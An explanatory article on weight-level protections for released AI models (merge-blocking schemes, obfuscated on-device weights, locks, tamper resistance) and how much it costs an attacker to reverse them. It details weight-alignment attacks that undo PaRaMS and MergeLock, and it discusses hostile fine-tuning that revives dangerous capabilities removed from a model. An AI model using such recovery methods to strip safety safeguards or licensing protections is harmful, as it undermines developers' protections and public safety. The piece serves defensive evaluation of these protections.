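# Reversing Weight-Level Protection of Released AI Models: What Recovery Costs an Attacker

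## What is weight-level protection, and what counts as reversing it?

Weight-level protection is a change to an AI model's weights (its stored numbers), or to how its developer trained them, that blocks some use of the model after the developer has handed it over. Most of the research concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot close a model once its weights are public, though it can release a proprietary model's weights later.

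A company that serves its model over the internet can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe that someone who has downloaded the weights can trivially disable any such external tool. The developer therefore has to build any remaining protection into the weights, which the person who downloaded them can also change. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make the work onerous. The value of a protection can then be roughly measured by how much work it takes to reverse, and what counts as reversing it depends on what the protection was for.

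### Weights, base models and merging

A neural network passes information through layers of simple processing units called neurons. A weight is the strength of the connection between two neurons, and training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on narrower data, such as radiological images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning needs far less computation, which is why so many specialised models are small modifications of a public base model.

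One can write the modification down exactly. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, one subtraction per weight:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the complete list of a model's weights. To merge several fine-tuned models that share a base, one adds their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scaling number $\lambda$, and puts the result back on the base:

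$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_n)$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after fine-tuning on traffic signs and 0.48 after fine-tuning on satellite photographs. The two task vectors have entries of +0.03 and −0.02 for that weight, so with $\lambda = 1$ the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51. Merging consists only of repeating this sum for every weight. It involves no training, although Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data.

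This works, though it is not obvious that it should. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from image classifiers, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists it replaced. With all eight tasks in one model, the best result was 91.2%. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) repeats the usual explanation from earlier work, which is that models fine-tuned from the same base end up in the same "basin", a region of possible weights where error stays low, so a blend of two of them tends to be a good model too. Merging has become common. Wei and colleagues counted nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Many developers there publish only an adapter, a compact file holding the update to the base model's weights, and the same arithmetic applies to adapters.

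### Four aims and four attackers

**The protected model works on its own but merges badly.** Wei and colleagues imagine a company that publishes a fine-tuned model under a licence to showcase its work. A "free-rider" ignores the licence and merges the model into their own, acquiring its specialised skill for almost nothing. The free-rider has full access to the published weights and owns a model fine-tuned from the same base, but lacks the computing budget for heavy training. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formally states the defender's two conditions: the protected model must perform on its own task exactly as before, and merging it with another model must give a much worse result than merging the unprotected version would. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first condition to good standalone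 performance, because it builds the protection in during fine-tuning. It compares merges against an unprotected update of similar quality.

An attack's success should be measured by the accuracy of the merged model, because the protected model already works by itself. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, an image classifier for house-number digits scored 97.46% by itself. After it was merged with models for six other tasks, the merged model scored 84.13% if the classifier was unprotected and 7.12% if it was protected. An attacker who completely defeats the defence would therefore restore the merged model's accuracy to about 84%. The attacker would not get 97% from the merged model, because merging lowers accuracy even without protection, and the protected classifier still has that accuracy by itself.

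**The weights are hidden, or useless without a key.** Here the attacker wants the model itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuned models that run on a customer's own device. A trusted execution environment (hardware whose contents the device's owner cannot read) guards part of the computation, and the rest runs on disguised weights. The attacker is the device's owner, who lets the system run as designed and records everything that leaves the guarded part. The attacker also works out which public base model the developer started from and queries the protected model to collect some labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the original training set. The attack succeeds if it produces a surrogate model whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the original's, even if it doesn't recover every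 weight.

That criterion also needs a baseline. An attacker with a public base model and a few labelled examples could fine-tune a decent surrogate without looking at the disguised weights. The surrogate's accuracy is the black-box baseline, and an attack on the disguised weights has extracted something from them only to the extent that it exceeds that accuracy.

Key-based schemes apply the same idea to weights that an outsider may hold in full. In the scheme that *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes, a user with the key gets full accuracy and a user without it gets close to random guessing. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) has the developer release part of a language model in a converted form, so that the original weights are missing. The attacker is an unauthorised user who fills the gap with random numbers and tries to train them into shape. For Mistral-7B, an open model of about seven billion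 parameters, that means learning 1.05 billion weights afresh. Restored performance has its most ordinary meaning in these cases: the accuracy of the original model, in the hands of someone who was not supposed to have it. (The categories do overlap. The merge protection of Wang and colleagues also comes with a key, which lets authorised users restore the mergeable original.)

**The model resists adaptation.** *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that anyone may run but that the developer does not want others to fine-tune. The assumed attacker sees all the published weights and knows how the defence works, but does not know the private information used to create it, such as random choices. This assumption follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping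 its design secret. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

Nothing in the locked model's accuracy needs restoring, since it answers about as well as the original. The defence attacks the price of adaptation instead. Write $C(f \to p)$ for the least that anyone must spend to bring the original model $f$ to performance $p$ on some new task, and $C(g \to p)$ for the same with the locked model $g$. Sakamoto and colleagues call a model locked with factor $\kappa > 1$ if, for every task and target,

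$$C(g \to p) \ge \kappa \cdot C(f \to p)$$

The definition counts compute in GPU-hours, including the failed trials an attacker runs while searching for settings that work. Reversing the protection means reducing the compute needed to adapt the protected model back towards what the original needs. The definition does not distinguish between good and bad purposes, so the factor $\kappa$ also applies to a hospital that wants to tune the model on its own records.

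**A dangerous capability is blocked or absent.** The developer of a general model may want it to be no help with, say, biological weapons. One approach trains the model after pretraining to refuse such requests or to suppress what it knows, but the knowledge may remain in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities the model already has, and that a little more training can revive them. Another approach filters the relevant text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

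In this case, the attacker wants to get as many harmful responses as possible while keeping as much of the model's ordinary ability as possible, two goals that *Gradient Immunity* (2026) combines into one objective. The second goal matters because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use. "Restored" is also a poor description of a filtered model, which never had the capability. The attacker has to teach it, so the sensible comparison is with a similar model trained on the unfiltered data.

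A defence of this kind is usually called tamper resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures it by how long an attacker must train the released model on a given dataset. The model's error on that dataset starts above $\epsilon$, the level that would count as having learned it, and resistance is the expected number of training updates before the error reaches $\epsilon$. This number depends on which weights the attacker trains, the optimiser and the step sizes, so a guarantee against one attack implies nothing about another. A stronger guarantee has to hold for every attack in a stated family. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

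### Swapping two neurons

Merge protection changes a model's weights so that the model behaves the same in normal use but breaks when its weights are added to another model's. This is possible because many different lists of weights describe the same function. Switching from one such list to another is called a function-preserving transformation, and the simplest example uses a network with two neurons.

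The network takes one number $x$. Each of its two neurons multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The output is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. Neuron A has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and neuron B has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight −4.

- For $x = 1$, A gives 2 and B gives 0, so the output is $3 \times 2 + (-4) \times 0 = 6$.
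- For $x = -1$, A gives 0 and B gives 1, so the output is $3 \times 0 + (-4) \times 1 = -4$.

Storing B first and A second changes the incoming weights from (2, −1) to (−1, 2) and the outgoing weights from (3, −4) to (−4, 3). For $x = 1$ the output is $(-4) \times 0 + 3 \times 2 = 6$, and for $x = -1$ it is $(-4) \times 1 + 3 \times 0 = -4$. These outputs are the same as before, as they would be for any input, because the swap only changes the order in which the same two terms are added.

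The general version replaces the swap with a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders a list. For a layer that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the new weights are

$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^{\top}$$

Reordering before $\sigma$ has the same effect as reordering after it, so the output contains $P^{\top}P$. This is the identity, so the permutation cancels.

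Merging adds weights by position, so swapping the units in one network changes the merged result. Averaging the swapped network with an unswapped copy makes both incoming weights 0.5 and both outgoing weights −0.5. The merged network then outputs −0.5 instead of 6 for $x = 1$, and 0 instead of −4 for $x = -1$. Averaging two unswapped copies would return the original network.

The swap also distorts the task vector. If the base model's incoming weights are (1.9, −1.1), the true task vector at those positions is (0.1, 0.1). The task vector computed from the swapped weights is (−2.9, 3.1), which is almost entirely an artefact of the swap.

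Besides permutation, one can divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, allow more freedom. Wang and colleagues insert an arbitrary invertible matrix at one point and its inverse at the next.

### Routes to recovery

An attacker can learn a lot from the base model. In the example, the swapped incoming weights (−1, 2) are at a squared distance of 18.02 from the base model's (1.9, −1.1), and swapping them back cuts the distance to 0.02. Weight alignment is the search for the transformation that brings altered weights back into correspondence with a reference model. In its simplest form it needs no data or training. It is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values, which concerns what a model does, for example when developers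 reward outputs that people prefer. Both senses can appear in the same paper, as when Jang and colleagues worry that merging lets users get around a model's "safety alignment", meaning its trained good behaviour.

In fine-tuning recovery, the attacker trains the protected model further until the lost performance comes back or the unwanted capability appears. This does not require exactly reversing what the developer did, but it does require data and computation.

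In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the protected model's outputs, without using its weights. Wei and colleagues expect this to defeat any merge protection that leaves the model working, but they judge it impractical because it needs extra data and costs more than fine-tuning a fresh model from the base. Sakamoto and colleagues say that distilling a comparable unlocked language model costs about as much as pretraining one, and that no lock can withstand an attacker with that budget. Their estimate is higher because the attacker on a locked model has to reproduce everything it can do, while the free-rider copies only one narrow skill onto a public base model. Distillation also copies only the behavior a model shows, so it is little help to an attacker who lacks the key to a locked model or wants a capability the model does not display.

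## How should the cost of recovery be measured?

A recovery that costs $500 is cheap if an equally good model costs $2 million to train, and pointless if one costs $100. The recovery ratio compares the two. Fix a performance target $p$, such as 84% accuracy on a given test after merging. Then divide the least an attacker must spend to reach $p$ with the protected weights by the least anyone must spend to reach $p$ from random starting weights:

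$$R_C(p) = \frac{C_{\text{recover}}(p)}{C_{\text{scratch}}(p)}, \qquad R_D(p) = \frac{D_{\text{recover}}(p)}{D_{\text{scratch}}(p)}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. $D$ is the amount of training data, measured in labelled examples or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A ratio near zero means that the protection barely slowed the attacker, and a ratio near one means that the protected weights saved the attacker almost no computation or data.

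The target accuracy matters because the last few points usually require the most data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes how error in fine-tuning usually falls quickly with the first examples and then levels off. An attacker aiming for 80% may therefore need far less data than one aiming for 90%, and two people could get very different ratios from the same experiment by choosing different targets.

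### Counting operations

The standard estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and $D$ the number of tokens the model processes. Running one token forwards through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, credits the rule to papers by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and multiplies by the number of passes when a model goes over the same data repeatedly.

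Take a model of 7 billion parameters that its developer trained on 2 trillion tokens, and an attacker who fine-tunes it on 10 million:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{17}$$

If the attack reaches the target, the recovery ratio for computation is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, or five in a million. The model's size cancels, so this is simply 10 million tokens divided by 2 trillion. Going over the 10 million tokens three times would triple the ratio for computation and leave the ratio for data where it was. (For weight alignment without data, the data ratio is zero, and one has to count the operations of the matching procedure directly.)

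A published training run shows how operations translate into money. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model of about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations for this run, and multiplying the reported GPU-hours by the reported speeds gives almost the same figure. They put the cost of the run's 22,514 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards at about $6,900. At the same speed and price, fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens would take about ten GPU-minutes and cost about five cents.

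A larger open-weight model costs far more to train, but not far more to fine-tune. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, most of them spent on an initial 5.5 trillion tokens. Training on another ten million tokens at the same rate would cost about $4, plus the cost of loading and testing the model.

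Regulators already use a ratio of this kind to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that threshold is $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 67,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run above used.

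### Why the ratio stops at one

No protection can push the ratio above one against an attacker who knows the costs, because that attacker can delete the protected weights and train a new model. If the cheapest attack on the weights costs $C_{\text{attack}}$, then

$$C_{\text{recover}} = \min(C_{\text{attack}},\, C_{\text{scratch}}) \le C_{\text{scratch}}$$

A particular attack can still cost more than training a new model from scratch. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found that small models pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on very large amounts of Python code ended up worse than models trained on Python alone. They called this effect "ossification", meaning that the pretrained weights were a poor starting point from which the model had trouble recovering. An attacker in that position would do better to discard the weights and start again, which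 brings the ratio back to one. An attacker who doesn't know the costs in advance may try recovery, fail, and then have to pay for training from scratch as well.

The limit also caps the factor $\kappa$ by which a lock like that of Sakamoto and colleagues can raise the cost of fine-tuning. If ordinary adaptation costs five millionths of what training from scratch costs, as in the example, then $\kappa$ cannot exceed 200,000. A lock with $\kappa = 1{,}000$ raises the recovery ratio only to 0.005. Whether that deters anyone depends on the model's training cost, half a per cent of which is about $14,000 for Olmo 3 and about $35 for Puro-2B.

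The cost of training from scratch also falls over time. The denominator should therefore be the cheapest current way to build an equally good model, whatever the original developer paid. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019 and that a better-scoring model now takes about $73. Suppose OpenAI had protected GPT-2 with something that cost $100 to undo. The recovery ratio would have been about 0.002 in 2019. It would be one today, because nobody would bother with the protected weights. (Recovery may get cheaper over the years too, though better pretraining methods don't necessarily help someone who is only fine-tuning.)

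### The public base model as a yardstick

For most protected models, the cost of training from scratch is too high a baseline, because almost any attack looks cheap by comparison. The developer usually started from a public base model, and the attacker can download the same one for free. The attacker can therefore leave the cost of pretraining out of the budget, which *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) observes is usual among people who fine-tune a downloaded model.

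Starting from a public model is also better than training from scratch over a wide range of budgets. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared the two approaches for building a model in a particular language. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model was more efficient up to between 144 and 283 billion training tokens, depending on the language. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a project that tried both approaches for Tamil, at a combined cost of about $13,900. The fine-tuned version of Google's public Gemma model answered more everyday questions well than the model trained from scratch. The two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to show why, but an attacker would only need to know which was better.

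Suppose the developer made the 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a public base on a billion private tokens, which took $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An attacker who restores the model with 10 million tokens uses five millionths of the computation needed to train it from scratch, but a hundredth of what the developer used for fine-tuning. The second comparison is a better measure of what the attacker saved. It is still imperfect, because the attacker never had the private tokens and couldn't have repeated the developer's work with any amount of computation.

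The black-box baseline avoids this problem because the attacker has the same data and lacks only the protected weights. Zhou and colleagues compute it by fine-tuning every weight of the public model on 1% of the task data. At the other extreme, they add a "white-box" reference, in which the attacker fine-tunes the unprotected weights on the same 1%. When BERT-Base, a small language model, was tested on classifying sentences as positive or negative, the black-box attacker scored 58.2% and the white-box attacker 93.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the public model and a little data helped the attacker very little. If an attack on disguised weights reached 90%, about 32 points of that score would come from those weights.

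If the black-box attacker had scored 88%, the same attack would have gained only two points from the disguised weights. The developer would then have lost little, even if the attack had completely defeated the disguise.

The baseline depends on the strength of the black-box attack that was tested, and Zhou and colleagues call theirs an empirical reference rather than a formal bound. A better fine-tuning method, or more queries to the protected model, would raise it. The baseline also makes little sense where no comparable public model exists. If a developer locks a new pretrained model that is better than any open one, the attacker's main alternatives are training from scratch and distillation, and the original recovery ratio is the right measure.

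### A security game with budgets

Cryptographers often define security through a game, specifying what the attacker may see and do and what counts as winning. Zhou and colleagues define such a game for models that run on a customer's device, with three numerical parameters.

The device changes the disguise on the weights from time to time, and the observation budget $T$ is the number of different disguised versions the attacker may record. For each version, the attacker sees the input, the disguised weights and their product for every layer computed outside the guarded hardware. The labelled-data budget $B$ is the number of labelled examples the attacker may use for training. The attacker also knows how the disguise works, but not its keys, and may choose each new query based on earlier ones.

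At the end the attacker submits a surrogate model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ and wins if

$$\text{Acc}(\widehat{\mathcal{M}}) \ge \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}_{\text{vic}}) - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{\text{vic}}$ is the victim's model and both models take the same test. The third number, $\delta$, is the tolerated accuracy gap, which Zhou and colleagues set at five percentage points for classification tasks. Against a victim that scores 93%, a surrogate needs 88%.

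This is an improvement on saying that a scheme "resists extraction", because it specifies which attacker the scheme is supposed to resist. But the attacker may use any polynomial-time algorithm, which excludes methods whose running time grows too fast with the size of the problem but sets no specific limit on hours or dollars. A $10 attack and a $10 million attack therefore count the same, so one also needs the recovery ratio for computation. The winning condition also does not account for the black-box baseline. If the public model plus $B$ examples already comes within five points of the victim, the attacker wins without using the disguised weights, and no disguise could have prevented it.

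### Pricing weights in data

Data is often scarcer than computation, so it is useful to measure the value of a set of weights in data. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a text-trained model on a quantity $D_F$ of Python code, then worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. Subtracting $D_F$ from that amount gives the "effective data transferred", $D_T$, which is the amount of Python that the pretrained weights replaced.

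In one case, a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one trained from scratch on about a thousand times as many. The pretrained weights were thus worth some 300 million characters. The data version of the recovery ratio follows directly:

$$R_D = \frac{D_F}{D_F + D_T} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Across models of many sizes, they found that a simple formula fitted well:

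$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

For transfer from text to Python, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. The formula gives a multiple of nearly 500 for the case above, so it is a guide only to the order of magnitude. Because $\alpha$ is well below one, the multiple shrinks as the amount of data grows. With ten times as much Python, the pretrained weights replace only about one and a half times as much data as before, so the multiple falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretrained weights, and by extension stolen ones, help an attacker most when the attacker has very little data.

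One could evaluate a protection in the same way by measuring $D_T$ twice, once from the public base and once from the protected weights. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 labelled examples. Training the public base on them produces a model as good as one trained from scratch on 20,000 examples, while training the protected weights on them produces a model as good as one trained from scratch on 500,000. The protected weights therefore give the attacker the equivalent of 480,000 more examples than the base does. A perfect protection would reduce this difference to zero.

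The original formula has narrow support. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python, and the fit broke down once the fine-tuning data exceeded about a tenth of what a model could usefully absorb. They also left out the amount of pretraining, which Barnett added in 2024 by fitting an equation from earlier work on images to a 2.8-billion-parameter language model:

$$L = (A\, s^{-a} + G)\, d^{-b} + E$$

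Here $L$ is the model's error, $s$ is the number of pretraining steps, $d$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $E$ is the error that no training can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. As pretraining continues, the term with $s$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the error that comes from $G$. The fitted gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies from an invented universe, which a model could hardly have learned about from public text.

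This suggests that developers have the most to lose when there is a wide gap between their private data and anything public. An attacker can't do much with the base model and a few examples in that case, and the fine-tuned weights substitute for a lot of data that the attacker can't easily get. The gap is an imperfect guide, though. Barnett measured a fairly small gap (0.55) for a house cat's genome, probably because the model could learn little from a genome.

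The constants also don't carry over from one field to another. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 formula to heart recordings. Pretraining saved data on all six tasks, but the effect of size was reversed, with smaller pretrained models tending to save relatively more. Measuring the value of weights in data therefore requires fitting the curve again for each case.

### What a single number hides

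**Failed attempts.** Published training costs often include only the successful run. Luo and colleagues explain that the $6,900 for Puro-2B excludes failed and exploratory runs, small-scale experiments, data preparation and labour. *LinMix* (2026), which covers a project on choosing training data, lists about 34,000 GPU-hours for the reported experiments and 51,000 for the whole project. The gap can be much wider. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, a news summary of research by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and Emma Strubell, attributes 82% of one model family's GPU-hours to development.

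Attackers also have failed runs. If the attacker in the worked example needs 100 runs to find settings that work, the ratio rises from five in a million to five in ten thousand. The ratio must include failed runs for both the attacker and the developer or for neither, because counting only the attacker's makes a defence look stronger than it is.

The $6ND$ rule gives the same amount of computation for 10 million tokens of web text as for 10 million tokens written by specialists. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the datasets and tests of WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. The computation needed to train on a dataset of that kind could easily cost less than a thousandth of that. When scarce data is the obstacle, a tiny recovery ratio for computation is a poor measure of how hard the attack is.

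**Expertise.** Most of an attacker's cost lies in acquiring the hardware, code and know-how to run the first step of fine-tuning, and a count of operations leaves that out. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. On the 7-billion-parameter model in the example, that would be 0.015% of the original training computation. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has what they need to run thousands more at very little extra cost. A defence that raises the requirement from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore multiplies the computation by ten but may stop nobody.

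**Sharing.** The ratio describes one attacker, but recovered weights can be copied. If one person spends $10,000 to undo a protection and a thousand others download the result, the average cost is about $10, and those thousand need no expertise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) notes that a defence on released weights stays broken once someone breaks it. For a dangerous capability, the developer should therefore ask how much the most capable person willing to publish the result could afford to spend. Sharing matters somewhat less to a company protecting a commercial model, because the company can at least take legal action against whoever hosts the copy.

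**Untried attacks.** A reported recovery cost is the cost of the cheapest successful attack anyone has tried, so it is an upper bound on the true minimum. If an attack succeeds for $50, the protection costs at most $50 to undo. A failed attack, even one costing $50,000, doesn't rule out a cheaper one that works. A high recovery ratio is therefore much weaker evidence than a low one, especially when the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. For instance, Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that held their surrogate models to the black-box baseline on average, but they tested it with the attack they had designed for older disguises and leave an adaptive attack to future work.

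## Can weight alignment undo a protection that leaves the model working?

Weight alignment can mostly undo a merge protection that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Such a protection only rearranges the weights, so everything the developer trained into the model is still in the published file. An attacker who works out the rearrangement can reverse it, and the public base model is a good reference for doing so because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

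The main schemes of this kind are PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier. Researchers have restored merged accuracy to within about two points of the unprotected level for PaRaMS and MergeLock, and within about ten for MergeBarrier, by matching the protected weights to the base model without using any data. It is less clear how much of that accuracy the attacker could have had without the protected weights.

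### How the schemes rewrite a model

All three schemes work on transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and a small two-layer network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The attention layer contains several "heads" that run side by side. If $X$ holds the input, with one row per token, a head computes

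$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how strongly each token draws on the others. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it takes from them. The head size is $d$. Most experiments below use ViT-B/32, an image model from OpenAI's CLIP family with 12 blocks of 12 heads each. It represents each token by 768 numbers, and each head has size 64, so a head's query matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns.

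The four matrices appear only in the products $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V W_O$. A developer can therefore pick any invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ and publish

$$W_Q' = W_Q A, \qquad W_K' = W_K A^{-\top}, \qquad W_V' = W_V B, \qquad W_O' = B^{-1} W_O$$

$A$ cancels with its inverse in the first product, and $B$ cancels with its inverse in the second, so the head computes exactly what it did before.

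**PaRaMS.** The scheme of Wei and colleagues uses only diagonal matrices. A diagonal $A$ multiplies each column of the query matrix by its own random number and divides the matching column of the key matrix by the same number. In the MLP, PaRaMS reorders the neurons, as in the earlier example of two swapped neurons. Any order would preserve the function, so the scheme picks the one that puts the weights as far as possible from the base model's:

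$$\max_P \; \lVert W_{\text{pre}} - P\,W_{\text{ft}} \rVert^2$$

Merging then adds each neuron to an unrelated one. Reordering and scaling each do a lot of damage alone. On ViT-L/14, a larger relative of ViT-B/32, Wei and colleagues merged a protected classifier of car models with classifiers for six other tasks. Average accuracy was 5.90% with reordering alone, 10.92% with scaling alone and 4.99% with both. Scaling alone was less effective at protecting adapters for Llama 2, an open language model. Merged accuracy at classifying emotions fell from 96.1% to 52.7%, whereas the full scheme on whole models lowered it from 97.6% to 21.4%.

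**MergeLock.** Wang and colleagues do not change the MLP. The activation function between its two layers allows only reorderings and similarly simple changes. For each attention head, they build $A$ as the product $RPD$ of a random matrix $R$, a permutation $P$ and a diagonal scaling $D$, and they build $B$ the same way.

They also measured how far this moves the weights, using Euclidean distance from the base model. In a scene classifier, ordinary fine-tuning moved the query and key weights by 0.3 on average, PaRaMS by 20.1 and MergeLock by 270.3. A free-rider who subtracts the base model from the MergeLock version therefore gets a task vector about 900 times too long, and nearly all of it comes from the protection.

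**MergeBarrier**, introduced in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the query and key matrices by the same orthogonal matrix $P$, which is a rotation or a reflection. Because $PP^{\top}$ is the identity, $P$ cancels as before. The scheme chooses a $P$ that reverses the sign of the directions in which the query weights are largest. If someone then averages the protected model with an ordinary one, $-w$ and $w$ add up to zero, and the strongest features disappear from the merged model. The scheme reverses only some of the directions. Reversing all of them would do the most damage, but an attacker could undo that by changing every sign back.

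MergeBarrier's treatment of the MLP is different in kind. It replaces the activation function $\sigma$ with a polynomial, the first few terms of a Taylor expansion around a fixed point $z_0$:

$$W_2\,\sigma(z+b) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N} \widehat{W}_n\,(z-z_0)^n, \qquad \widehat{W}_n = W_2\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the output of the MLP's first layer and $b$ is its bias. The published file contains the matrices $\widehat{W}_n$ instead of $W_2$, so a free-rider has no matrix in the right format to add. The expansion is approximate, and it lowered one mathematics model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 58.76% to 57.88%. But when Li and colleagues merged that model with a general language model, the result scored 62.17% on the same test if the mathematics model was unprotected and 0.00% if it was protected.

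Llama 2, used in these tests, rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position before comparing them. A matrix that the developer inserts at this point cancels only if it commutes with those rotations, which rules out nearly all orthogonal matrices. Li and colleagues report almost unchanged accuracy for their protected Llama 2 models, so they presumably satisfied this condition, but they do not discuss it. The condition would also leave an attacker with far fewer matrices to search.

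### The first alignment tests

Wei and colleagues tested their own scheme against an adaptive attacker who solves the developer's problem in reverse. For the MLP layers, the attacker looks for the order of neurons that brings the weights as close as possible to the base model's. For the attention layers, the attacker fits the scaling factors that best turn the protected weights back into the base weights.

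On the house-number classifier from the earlier example, the attack raised merged accuracy from 7.12% to 80.32%, close to the unprotected 84.13%. It recovered about 95% of what the protection had taken away. (Wei and colleagues responded by also deleting some weights at random, which does change the outputs.)

Both rival teams got even better results against PaRaMS. Wang and colleagues protected each of eight image classifiers and merged it with one other model at a time. Average accuracy across the pairs was 85.1% without protection, 10.2% with PaRaMS, and 84.9% after they matched the neurons with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment. Li and colleagues attacked PaRaMS on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They paired each part of the protected MLP with its nearest counterpart in the base model and used the median ratio between protected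 and base attention weights as the scaling factor. Their merged models kept about 98.5% of the accuracy of unprotected merges.

MergeLock seemed to resist alignment. Wang and colleagues tried using the Kabsch algorithm, which finds the rotation that best aligns one set of points with another. The algorithm multiplies the two sets of weights together, factors the result into $U \Sigma V^{\top}$ and uses $UV^{\top}$ as the rotation. Over the same pairs, average accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 10.9%. They concluded that recovery is infeasible without data or a lot of computation.

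But this attack could not have succeeded, because MergeLock's secret matrices are not rotations. They include a scaling step, and a rotation leaves every length unchanged. For any rotation $R$,

$$\lVert W' R - W_{\text{pre}} \rVert \ge \bigl|\, \lVert W' \rVert - \lVert W_{\text{pre}} \rVert \,\bigr|$$

so if the protection has stretched the weights, no rotation can bring them back. The measured distances fit this explanation, since alignment reduced the distance for queries and keys only from 270.3 to 237.5. The test also looked for a single rotation to correct both matrices. Undoing MergeLock takes $A^{-1}$ for the queries and $A^{\top}$ for the keys, and these are the same only if $A$ is orthogonal. A failed attack with the wrong family of transformations says little about whether the right one would fail.

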